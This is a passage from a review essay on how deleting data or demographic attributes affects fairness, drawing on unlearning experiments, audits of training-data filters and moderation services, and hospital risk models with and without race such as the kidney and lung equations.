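The census data were the exception. Only about 10% of the records belong to the minority, so the largest deletion removed nearly all minority records. Performance fell sharply, and the gap became unstable even in the models trained with a fairness penalty, because the penalty needs enough people from both groups. In the models trained without a penalty, the gap narrowed as minority records disappeared. Oesterling and colleagues suggest that the deleted records may have been outliers, which is possible, but a narrower gap doesn't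 show that the remaining minority members received better predictions.

They also worry about a feedback loop, in which deletions make a model worse for a group, which gives more of the group's members a reason to leave. Their simulation fixes the requests in advance, so it can't test this.

### Chatbots that guess about strangers

Orsingher, De Min and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Under Imbalance*, extend the question to models that answer questions about images. They invented 4,000 people, with computer-generated faces and facts such as net worth and political orientation, and trained two open models on half of them. They then applied unlearning to make each model forget half of one group, asked it about the 2,000 people left out of training, and measured demographic parity.

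Parity makes more sense as a standard here than it did for diseases that are more common in one group, because the researchers spread the invented facts about evenly across the groups. A face therefore gives little or no real evidence of someone's politics or wealth, so any large difference between groups in the model's guesses is a bias.

| Model | Half of this group deleted | Parity gap, original | Parity gap, retrained | Parity gap, new method |
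|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Men with right-wing politics | 4.25 | 30.42 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adults with low net worth | 4.35 | 17.65 | 7.10 |
| Idefics3-8B | Men with right-wing politics | 7.08 | 22.00 | 1.02 |
| Idefics3-8B | Adults with low net worth | 0.78 | 12.99 | 6.35 |

Retraining, the standard by which researchers judge every other method, produced the large biases. After half of the right-wing men are deleted from the data, a smaller share of the remaining men are right-wing. The model applies that pattern to people outside the data, so it can harm those who never asked for anything to be deleted.

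The new method averages the model's internal activity for each forgotten person and removes the components that seem to reflect their group. It then adds the rest to the activity for retained people while training the model to give the retained people's answers. The method is more practical than reweighting because it doesn't need group labels, but its near-zero gap came with weaker privacy for the people who had asked to be forgotten and a less capable model. After forgetting right-wing men, Qwen still answered 34.8% of questions about the forgotten people correctly, compared with 17.2% for the retrained model and 74.9% for the original. Accuracy on the retained people fell from 67.2% to 57.6%, and the score on a general test of reasoning about images fell from 672 to 486.

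Deleting records can remove a false link between an attribute and an answer, as well as create one when the deletions come from one group. Aylapuram and colleagues used unlearning to remove such a link. CelebA contains about 60,000 smiling women but only about 10,000 smiling men, so a smile detector trained on it can learn to rely on gender. Unlearning improved demographic parity by up to 97% in this case, with little loss of accuracy. But the researchers chose which records to forget to achieve this, whereas real requests come from whoever decides to send them.

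### Who actually asks for deletion

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose who would request deletion. Real requests come from people exercising a legal right to erasure, which they may use for any reason, and there is little evidence about who does so.

Zhang and colleagues say that wealthier and more educated people are more likely to request deletion, a claim they took from two other works. De Min and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues as having found this, but they measured no requests. Their datasets lacked the personal details needed to simulate the pattern, so they simulated requests from each side in turn. Orsingher and colleagues cite research showing that people value privacy differently depending on their income, education and where they live. That is evidence about attitudes, and people who value privacy may not request deletion.

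If wealthy and educated people request deletion most often, the losses could fall on groups that models already serve well. But if people request deletion because a model treats them badly, as Bourtoule and colleagues suggest some may, the losses fall on the people already worst off. There is no direct evidence for either pattern.

The closest thing to real data is a 2019 study by Google researchers of requests under the right to be forgotten. De Min and colleagues report from it that 44.4% of requests concerning news websites related to crimes or professional wrongdoing, which is a reason for asking rather than a demographic group. Bourtoule and colleagues used the same study to design a scenario with three countries:

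| Country | Share of all records | Chance that a given person requests deletion | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.2% | 3 in a million | 38% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 30 in a million | 49% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 6 in a million | 13% |

The last column follows from the other two. The skew is strong, with a tenth of the people sending half of the requests, but there are only about six requests per million records. A group with 200 records would send, on average, about a thousandth of a request. The experiments that delete half of a group therefore correspond to a request rate tens of thousands of times as high as the one in this scenario.

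If the unlearning method works properly, isolated requests at this rate could hardly change any group's accuracy in a model trained on millions of people. The risk is greater for small datasets, such as recordings of patients with one speech disorder, where a few withdrawals remove a large share of the data. It is also greater when many people withdraw at once, for example after a scandal about misuse.

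Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, study coordinated deletion requests. They object to the usual practice of choosing forget sets at random, because real requests will depend on people's characteristics, their social circles and what the data contain. One example is a guild of romance novelists whose members vote to withdraw all their books.

In a simplified model, the learner memorizes the right answer for each subgroup of the population. If all of a subgroup's records are deleted, the learner has to guess and is wrong about that subgroup half the time. Suppose the population has two subgroups of equal size, and people can delete up to half of the expected number of records. By chance, one subgroup will usually have fewer records than the other, and only a subgroup that fits within the limit can be deleted completely. Requesters who share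 information know which subgroup to target and raise the expected error rate by 18.75 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for requesters who act separately and have to guess.

These requesters are also invented, and they try to do as much damage as possible, which few real people would, so their effect is a worst case. But the model shows that a small group can disappear from the data with little coordination and without intending any harm. If a subgroup makes up 3% of the population and has three records in the training data, three deletion requests raise its error rate from zero to 50% and the overall error rate by 1.5 points.

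## Audits of filtered data and released products

Developers discard far more data before training than deletion requests later remove from trained models. Most of this filtering is meant to keep out pornography, abuse and badly written pages. The filters don't target demographic attributes, but some have discarded certain groups' dialects, names and photographs at much higher rates than others'.

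### How a filter decides

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) studied the word blocklist used to filter C4, a collection of English web pages on which Google trained the language model T5. The list was originally meant to keep words such as "porn" out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. The filter discards any page that contains even one listed word, so long pages are more likely to be removed. It removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the text.

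Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the quality classifier OpenAI used for GPT-3 from its published description. They trained it to distinguish Wikipedia articles, books and popular web links from random web pages by their words and short phrases. A page scores well if it resembles the first group, whether or not it is accurate or well written.

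OpenAI trained classifiers to filter violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2. According to *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022), engineers started with a few hundred examples, had people label images the classifiers were likely to get wrong, and retrained the classifiers. They set the threshold to catch nearly all violent and sexual images, accepting many false alarms, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to remove what it has learned. The filters discarded about 5% of the training images, most of which were neither violent nor sexual.

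### Dialect and sexual orientation in C4

Dodge and colleagues measured what the blocklist removed by comparing C4 with and without it, and they published both versions. They used a classifier trained on 60 million tweets and US census data to assign each page to the variety of English it most resembled. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of white-aligned pages and 7.2% of the rest.

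In a sample of 100,000 pages that the list removed, only 31% belonged to clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters were about medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read 50 removed pages containing "lesbian" and 50 containing "gay", and judged 22% and 36% of them harmless, respectively, and the rest offensive or sexual. Several of the harmless pages were about same-sex marriage or dating.

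The dialect figures are uncertain. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American English to read C4 pages that the same classifier had assigned to their dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the pages to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those at 0.9 or above. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms and artists' names. The 42% therefore describes pages that share vocabulary with the dialect, and the rate for real writing in the dialect could be higher or lower. Still, a separate tool that detects grammatical features of African American English found every one of them less often after blocklist filtering. Leaving out "is", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering and became much rarer.

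The blocklist also removed many pages that the speakers considered stereotyping or unsuitable for a language model to imitate. They rated 24.5% of the remaining pages as stereotyping and 28.9% as unsuitable, though they agreed with one another on these two questions only slightly more often than chance. They thought 51% of the remaining pages with features of African American English probably weren't written by a native speaker, and some of these were corporate social media posts imitating the dialect. Turning off the blocklist would restore more African American English and more caricatures of it.

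The harm in C4 is representational erasure, meaning that some people's text is missing from the data. Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on C4 to work worse for those people, much as detoxification made GPT-2 worse at their dialect, but testing this would require training one model on data filtered with the blocklist and another on data filtered without it.

Newer collections also contain little African American English. Across the collections that Deas and colleagues examined, the classifier assigned between 0.0009% and 0.18% of pages to the dialect. A heavily filtered set of educational pages had the lowest share, and a lightly filtered collection had the highest. Of 16 automated filters, 13 gave mainstream American English better average scores than African American English. How much text the filters would remove because of this gap depends on where a developer sets the threshold,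 which the comparison didn't test.

### Whose writing a quality classifier keeps

Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of the GPT-3 classifier on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. They chose school newspapers because they could link each one to census data about its area. Schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas got higher scores. With other factors held constant, a doubling of local home values was associated with an average score one percentage point higher, and schools in fully urban counties scored about seven points higher than those in fully rural ones. Together, the school and area characteristics explained 14% of the variation between schools.

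Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food, while using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about five points. The scores had little relation to other measures of quality. Reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, and the scores of English exam essays depended far more on the question than on the grade.

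This is also evidence of representational erasure, though indirect. The study shows which text such a classifier rates higher, but the articles were a test set, not text that OpenAI discarded. An outsider can rebuild a filter from its description but can't see which pages OpenAI's own version removed.

Quality classifiers and abuse filters can also have opposite effects. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to five samples of about 100,000 web pages each and counted how many mentions of named people each filter removed. They looked up each person's sex and origin in a public database, using "postcolonial" for people from formerly colonized countries and minorities such as African Americans.

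| Mentions removed by | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier from another collection, Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier based on popular web links | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

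The word list removed women's names almost twice as often as men's, but it removed so few names that women's share of all mentions fell only from 21.5% to 21.2%. The classifier based on popular links raised their share to 24.7%. The word list and toxicity classifiers could still affect particular women, since the occupation they removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. Whether a language model should learn less about these women is hard to judge from these percentages.

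Outsiders can run this kind of test only on published filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers had become less open about filtering. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others, didn't describe any filter for harmful text.

### Women in the training images for DALL·E 2

OpenAI tested the effect of its image filters by training two copies of GLIDE, an earlier generator, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on the full data generated more men than women, and the one trained on the filtered data generated almost only men. OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%.

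OpenAI suggested that the original images may have shown women in sexualized contexts more often and that the classifiers may have been biased. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* repeats both explanations. The word counts alone don't explain the pictures of CEOs, because "woman" became only about 9% rarer relative to "man". Either the filters removed women from some contexts much more than from others, or the generator exaggerated a small imbalance.

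OpenAI repaired this by reweighting the remaining images, as De Min and colleagues later did for deletion requests, but without choosing the groups by hand:

1. Train a simple classifier on equal numbers of images from the full and the filtered data to guess which set an image came from.
2. For each remaining image, take the classifier's probability p that it came from the full set, and compute the weight p/(1 − p). An image with p = 0.8 gets a weight of 4.
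3. Multiply the image's contribution to the training loss by this weight.

The classifier has to be fairly weak, because one that learned the filter's exact rule would give every remaining image the same weight, and the repair would do nothing.

After reweighting, one of the words "man" and "woman" was 1% less frequent than in the full data and the other was 1% more frequent, but OpenAI's account switches their order at this point, so it isn't clear which is which. The generator's images also became much more like those of the unfiltered model. But reweighting aimed to match the full data, and a model trained on that data already produced more images of male CEOs than of female ones. As with deletion requests, reweighting also can't restore the variety of the discarded images.

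The harm here was representational erasure, and OpenAI could trace it to the filter because it had both datasets and both models. Someone with access only to the finished product can count how many of its images of CEOs show men, but can't tell whether that number results from the filter or the original web images. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, has an entry on DALL·E 2 that includes press articles and OpenAI's summary of the risks. One of the articles shows generated images of lawyers and flight attendants taken from that summary.

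Outsiders have studied the filter used to build LAION, a public image collection on which Stable Diffusion was trained. The filter uses CLIP to score how well each image matches its caption and discards low-scoring pairs. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) repeated the procedure on 12.8 million pairs from a similar collection and kept the highest-scoring 30%. Face-analysis software found about 11,000 images with a single face in a subsample. Men outnumbered women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterward, so women's share fell from about 41% to 38%. The decline was among adult women, since girls, including teenagers, passed the filter more often than boys of the same age.

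Captions with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender" passed much less often than captions with other identity words, although the filter doesn't look for offensive content. Images that the software associated with Black people passed most often and those it associated with Asian people passed least often, so the filter didn't consistently disadvantage racial minorities. The software guesses these labels and makes more mistakes for some groups than for others.

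### Safety filters that run after training

Companies also screen what users type and what models answer. A guardrail is a separate model that labels a text safe or unsafe, and the product can then block it. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested three guardrails and four training-data filters on sentences from the web. The table shows the share of sentences that each system flagged, by the kind of person mentioned:

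| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These rates are so high because the researchers computed them on sentences that at least one training-data filter had already flagged, so they don't show how often a guardrail would block an ordinary sentence about a transgender person. The selection can also distort the comparison between groups. Transgender mentions rarely matched a second word list, which contains mostly racist and misogynist slurs, so more of those in the sample must have matched C4's list, which includes sexual vocabulary. The guardrails may then have reacted to the sexual content rather than to the identity.

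The same caution applies to the most extreme result. C4's word list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, but a classifier trained on hateful posts flagged only 0.4%. These rates suggest that many of the sentences came from one type of page, perhaps sexual advertising.

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails flagged. This suggests that the systems flag too much, but the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the share worth keeping may be lower in typical flagged text. The students disagreed with each other about 15% of the time. They saw reasons to remove some advertisements for sex work, which objectified women, but also to keep them, because sex workers would otherwise disappear from the data.

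Measuring unequal error requires texts with known correct labels. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) used four collections of such texts and sent about five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 statements were hateful, so the service wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

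They also replaced words for minorities with words for the corresponding majority and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. On average, sentences with "gay" got hate scores 0.24 higher than their majority versions, on a scale from 0 to 1. For "LGBTQ+" the difference was only 0.05, and words for Latinos mostly scored lower than words for white people. OpenAI's service was the least sensitive to these changes.

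The services also missed hate speech. In a collection of harmless statements and subtle hate speech, mostly machine-written, Jigsaw's service missed 75.4% of the hateful statements and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. Making a filter less strict to protect harmless speech about a group may expose that group to more abuse.

The audit by Hartmann and colleagues is the clearest evidence of unequal error in a released product, and it needed no access to the models. Its results depend on the labels, however. When the team reread a sample of the mistakes, they judged 10% of OpenAI's supposed false alarms and 13% of Jigsaw's to be hateful. They ran the tests in 2024, and the companies may have changed their services since.

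### Refusals and flattened answers

A chatbot can also refuse to discuss a group, or describe it in only one way. OpenAI's system card for DALL·E 3 lists refusals by ChatGPT among its safeguards for sensitive topics. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that had GPT write 3,309 synopses of popular American television shows. OpenAI's moderation service flagged a substantial share of them, and some genres more than others. This shows that a safety filter can flag synopses of mainstream entertainment, but differences between genres don't show whether it treats demographic groups differently.

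In October 2026, the news site QueerAF reported that popular AI models framed transgender people as medical or legal issues in 94% of responses (Parsons, 2026). If the models present transgender people mainly as patients or parties to legal disputes, this is the subtler kind of representational erasure that Engelmann and Susser describe, in which a group is present but described in terms set by others. How much the figure means depends on the questions, because asking why people are transgender invites a medical answer. Comparing these responses with answers to the same questions about another group would help interpret the figure.

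Anyone can test whether a released chatbot treats demographic groups differently by asking it matched questions many times and counting refusals and framings. Finding the cause would require access to the company's earlier versions of the model, because a one-sided answer could come from the web pages it was trained on, a training-data filter, alignment or a guardrail.

Complaints are harder to interpret. QueerAF's *AI systems are censoring queer content and reducing LGBTQIA+ visibility* (2026) is one example, and Hartmann and colleagues cite social media research in which wrongful removal of posts about disability led people to censor themselves or leave. Such reports can reveal a harm that no benchmark covers, but they can't be used to calculate how often it occurs, because nobody counts the conversations that went well.

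Not every absence harms the group. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that wrote in mainstream American English. Many speakers of African American English may want a chatbot that understands the dialect but doesn't answer in it, so an audit that counts only how often the dialect appears in the output could record a failure where users see none.

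## Patient-record comparisons with and without race

Researchers use hospital records to test the effects of removing race from a model. The records hold both what a doctor knew at the time and what later happened to the patient, whereas an audit of a filter usually can't follow the people affected. Researchers fit the same risk model with and without patients' race, apply both versions to patients held back from training, and use the recorded outcomes to compare the two versions' errors within each racial group.

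Most of these models are simple equations with a dozen or so inputs, such as age, blood tests and tumor stage. Deleting race from such an equation usually removes more of the information about race than deleting it from an image network, which can often infer race from the X-ray. But because these comparisons are calculations on past records, they show only what a model would have predicted, not how a doctor would have acted on the prediction.

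### Missed cancer recurrences

After surgery for colorectal cancer, doctors decide how closely to monitor each patient for recurrence. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt et al., 2023) compared models for this decision on 4,230 patients of a Californian health system. One model left out race and ethnicity, while another included them and let their effect vary with the cancer's stage. Both flagged anyone with a predicted three-year risk of at least 5%, a low threshold because missing a recurrence is much worse than doing an unnecessary test.

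| Group | Patients | Cancer returned within 3 years | Recurrences missed, without race → with race | False-positive rate, without race → with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,249 | 9.5% | 3.1% → 7.9% | 69.1% → 64.1% |
| Black | 554 | 13.8% | 8.3% → 7.0% | 65.0% → 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 937 | 13.0% | 12.0% → 9.2% | 70.0% → 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 490 | 12.5% | 10.0% → 1.6% | 64.4% → 81.9% |
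| All | 4,230 | 11.2% | 7.2% → 7.3% | 68.2% → 69.9% |

Leaving out race barely changed the overall rate of missed recurrences, but it changed whose recurrences the model missed. Based on the percentages, each model missed roughly 34 recurrences. Without race, about 7 of these were in White patients and 27 in everyone else, compared with about 17 and 18 when race was included. As in the two-group cutoff example, the extra misses were in the groups in which the disease is more common.

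The evidence is weakest for Black patients, for whom the models with and without race differed by only about one missed recurrence. Leaving out race made their predicted risks less accurate, too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk ones. But the model without race ranked Black patients by risk more accurately, with an AUC of 0.79 compared with 0.76. Race is the same for everyone in the group, so it can't change their ranking by itself. The lower AUC with race must come from letting the effect of race vary with stage, or from the changes this caused elsewhere in the equation.

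Khor and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which weighs recurrences found against false alarms. At a 5% threshold, one missed recurrence counts as much as 19 false alarms. On this measure, including race slightly helped Hispanic and Asian patients and slightly hurt White and Black patients. For Hispanic patients, watching everyone closely had a higher net benefit than using any of the models. The researchers conclude that omitting race can harm minority patients, but their results support this better for Hispanic and Asian patients than for Black patients.

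More elaborate uses of race did worse. Training a separate model for each group lowered the AUC from 0.72 to 0.68 for both Hispanic and Asian patients, probably because each model had too few patients to learn from.

### When a group's records are less reliable

Race can also help a model by indicating how reliable its other inputs are. Having a relative with colorectal cancer raises a person's own risk, but a medical record can only include the family history that the patient knew and the doctor asked about. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* examined the records of 522,105 US primary care patients and found that the availability and completeness of family history differed by sex, race, ethnicity and preferred language.

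Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied the effects of removing race using data on 77,836 adults from the southeastern United States, 69.1% of them Black. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history of colorectal cancer (5.9% compared with 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2% compared with 4.4%), although a slightly higher share of them developed the cancer within ten years (1.5% compared with 1.3%). A reported family history was associated with 1.74 times the odds of cancer among White participants but with no detectable difference among Black participants (0.98 times).

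The model without race gave family history a single weight of 1.26, which is too low for White participants and too high for Black participants. When Zink and colleagues added race and let the weight differ by race, the model ranked people by risk only slightly better (the AUC rose from 0.606 to 0.613), but the effect on screening was much larger. If a clinic screened the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, Black people would make up 66.1% of those screened if the model left out race and 74.4% if it included race. Given the cohort's makeup, adding race would raise the share of Black participants selected from about 48% to about 54% and lower the share of White participants selected from about 55% to about 41%.

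Zink and colleagues call underreporting an important contributor to this result, but it can't explain most of it. Suppose a family history raises the odds of cancer 1.8 times in both groups, everyone who reports one is right, and half of the Black participants who have one don't report it. Only about 6% of those reporting no family history would have one, and the measured effect would fall from 1.8 to about 1.7, not to 0.98. Some of the positive reports may also be wrong, for example if people misremember which cancer a relative had, or inherited risk may account for less of the cancer in this group. The model with race works better whatever the reason, but a hospital that hopes to do without race by taking better family histories needs to know the reason.

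### The kidney equation

In the kidney equation, the race term made Black patients look healthier. Doctors estimate how much blood the kidneys filter per minute from creatinine, a waste product that builds up when they fail. *No Race-Ethnicity Adjustment in CKD-EPI Equations Is Required* gives the standard equation from 2009. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per deciliter, it is

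filtration rate = constant × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black.

The developers included race as a factor because Black participants in earlier studies had higher creatinine on average at the same measured kidney function. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the conjectured reason was that Black Americans had more muscle, which produces creatinine.

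In the United States, patients not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their filtration rate falls to 20. If a White man's estimate is exactly 20, a Black man of the same age with the same creatinine gets 23.2 and doesn't qualify. His kidneys must deteriorate until the estimate without the race factor is about 17.3.

Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, tested the alternatives on 4,050 people, 579 of them Black, whose filtration rate had been measured directly. The table shows the median error of each equation:

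| Equation using creatinine | Black participants | Other participants | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the race factor | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| Same equation, race factor deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| New equation fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

Judged by accuracy, removing race looks like a mistake. Deleting the race factor from the old equation nearly doubled the size of the error for Black participants. The new equation's error for them was about as large as the old one's, but in the opposite direction, and its error for everyone else was larger.

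The direction of the error mattered for transplants because a lower estimate of kidney function qualifies a patient sooner. After the new equation replaced the old one, American transplant programs had to correct the waiting times of Black candidates whom the race factor had delayed. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) reports a study of this policy by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, which covered 181,314 candidates. Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 candidates got back a median of 1.7 years of waiting time. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, while the rate for other candidates did not change significantly. Transplant rates then fell slowly and at the same pace in both groups.

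Transplant counts are the strongest evidence that removing race from a risk model helped patients, because they measure outcomes instead of predictions. But the benefit came from restoring waiting time to Black candidates, so programs had to know which candidates were Black and have their old laboratory results. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that, of 274 eligible Black patients at one center, 109 regained waiting time and 104 lacked the required documents.

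The same lower estimates can harm Black patients in other decisions. Inker and colleagues warn that doctors may overdiagnose kidney disease and withhold drugs that are unsafe when kidney function is low. For other patients, the higher estimates could delay diagnosis or expose them to those drugs.

### The lung equation

A lung test measures how much air a person can blow out, and doctors compare the result with the amount expected from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Black adults blow out 10% to 15% less air than White adults on average, and for decades the equations for the expected amount treated this difference as normal.

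Suppose, using invented volumes, that the old equations predict 4.0 liters for a White man and 3.5 for a Black man, while the race-neutral equation predicts 3.8 for both. Switching to the race-neutral equation moves a Black man who blows out 3.0 liters from 86% of his predicted value to 79%, just below the 80% that doctors often treat as the edge of normal. It moves a White man who blows out 3.1 liters from 78% to 82%, into the normal range.

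In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, the race-neutral equations raised the recorded severity of disease for 22.8% of Black patients and lowered it for 19.3% of White patients, and hardly anyone moved the other way. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* reports a similar shift at a safety-net hospital, where normal results became less common for Black patients and more common for White and Hispanic patients.

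Whether this helps a Black patient depends on how the result is used. A worse lung function result can lead to earlier treatment, a higher place on a transplant list or larger disability payments. It can also disqualify someone from firefighting or lead a surgeon to decide that an operation for lung cancer is too risky. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* notes that the change could redirect billions of dollars, although the US Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the estimates for disability pay.

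Both equations predict illness about equally well, so accuracy doesn't determine which one to use here either. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites studies in which adjusting for race did not improve predictions of clinical events or complications after surgery, and low lung function was similarly associated with mortality in every racial group. It also cites evidence that the adjustment can hide emphysema in Black patients. These findings suggest that at least part of the difference in lung function treated as normal between racial groups was damage. The American Thoracic Society recommended the race-neutral equations in 2023.

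### Predicting what doctors did

Unlike a cancer recurrence, a hospital admission is a decision that someone makes about a patient. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 376,211 emergency visits to a Boston hospital to predict which patients its doctors would admit. The doctors had admitted 43.4% of White patients, 28.6% of Black patients and 25.0% of Hispanic patients.

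Adding race barely changed the AUC (0.838 without it, 0.839 with it), but it lowered the average predicted chance of admission by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 points for White patients. If doctors had been less likely to admit Black and Hispanic patients than equally ill White patients, race helped the model copy that pattern, and removing it would help those patients. If the groups differed in illness in ways the triage records missed, race may have supplied real information, as it did in the screening model. The data can't show which is true because they record only whether patients were admitted, not whether they needed to be.

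Khor and colleagues' study has a milder version of this problem. They identified recurrences from diagnosis codes and treatment patterns, so they may have missed some in patients who rarely saw a doctor.

### Why the same act helps and harms

Removing race had opposite effects in these studies partly because the race terms changed Black patients' scores in opposite ways. The cancer-screening term raised their estimated risk, while the kidney term raised their estimated kidney health. A race term in a risk score can also lower estimated risk. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026) describes a heart failure equation, fitted to about 40,000 hospital patients from 2005 to 2007, that gives a Black patient a lower risk of dying than an otherwise identical patient of another race.

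| Model | Removing race makes a Black patient look | Decisions where this can help | Decisions where this can harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer screening | Less at risk | Avoiding unnecessary tests | Getting screened |
| Kidney function | Sicker | Specialist care, transplant waiting time | Access to some drugs |
| Lung function | Sicker | Diagnosis, disability pay | Some jobs and operations |
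| Heart failure | More at risk | Closer treatment in the hospital | Unnecessary intensive care |

The direction in which a race term shifts estimates isn't enough to determine whether the term belongs in a model. The colorectal cancer terms tracked a difference in disease that the other inputs missed, so deleting them produced worse estimates for some of the patients who most needed follow-up. The kidney factor tracked a real difference in creatinine, and deleting it also made the estimates less accurate. Deleting it still helped patients who needed transplants, because the old equation's errors tended to make Black patients look healthier than they were, which can delay a transplant by years. A developer therefore has to know which error does more harm in the decision the model informs. One equation often informs several decisions, and the right choice for one may be wrong for another.

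### Objections to race as an input

Many doctors object to race terms even where they improve predictions. In *AMA's Call race-based algorithms what they are*, the American Medical Association argues that race terms reinforce racial essentialism, the belief that race is a fixed biological trait. A doctor who sees a separate "normal" for Black patients' lungs may stop asking why those lungs hold less air. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a physician describes having to guess or ask a patient's race to use a heart-risk calculator. The physician welcomes PREVENT, a newer set of equations that doesn't require race.

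Race is also a crude measure, and adjustments based on it don't transfer well between countries. *Performance of glomerular filtration rate estimation equations in Congolese healthy adults* tested an older American kidney equation on 93 people in Kinshasa. Their measured filtration rate averaged 92. The equation gave 105.5 with its factor for Black patients and 87.2 without it, so the factor turned a small underestimate into a larger overestimate.

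The main reply comes from the economist Charles Manski, who argues in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) that race-free assessment would harm patients of all races because knowing more about patients allows better predictions and decisions. A doctor who knows a patient's race can always ignore it, so the best decision made with race is at least as good, on average, as the best one made without it.

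This holds only under conditions that the studies above show can fail. The model needs enough patients from each group, which Khor and colleagues' separate models lacked. It must predict what patients need rather than what doctors did. Its race term must also fit the people it is used on, and the American kidney factor did not fit people in Kinshasa. The argument also applies to decisions made for one patient's benefit. A transplant list divides scarce organs among many patients, so a more accurate estimate doesn't by itself show that the division is fair.

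Khor and colleagues trace part of the dispute to two ideas of fairness. One is that patients with the same clinical facts should get the same care, which favors leaving race out. The other is that groups with worse outcomes should get more care, which can favor keeping it. They regard using race as a short-term fix that can direct care to people at higher risk but doesn't address why their risk is higher.

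Guidance has mostly moved toward removal, but slowly. The Markup's *Is the Patient Black?* (2025) counted 42 risk calculators that still used race or ethnicity as of March 2025, along with 15 medications, five medical devices, five laboratory tests and one therapy recommendation. The Digital Medicine Society's *Removing Harmful Race-Based Clinical Algorithms* offers a toolkit based on nine New York hospitals that removed such algorithms. The Council of Medical Specialty Societies' *Reconsidering Race in Clinical Algorithms* (2023) puts evaluation before implementation, which is the better order because the effects of removal varied so much in these cases.

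### Measuring the cause instead

If race stands in for something else, a doctor may be able to measure that factor directly. For kidney function, the best candidate is cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. Inker and colleagues found that equations without race that used both substances were more accurate than those using either alone, with smaller differences between Black and other participants. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* pooled five tests of equations that use both and found the same average error, 1.8, for both groups, though the estimate for Black participants was much less certain.

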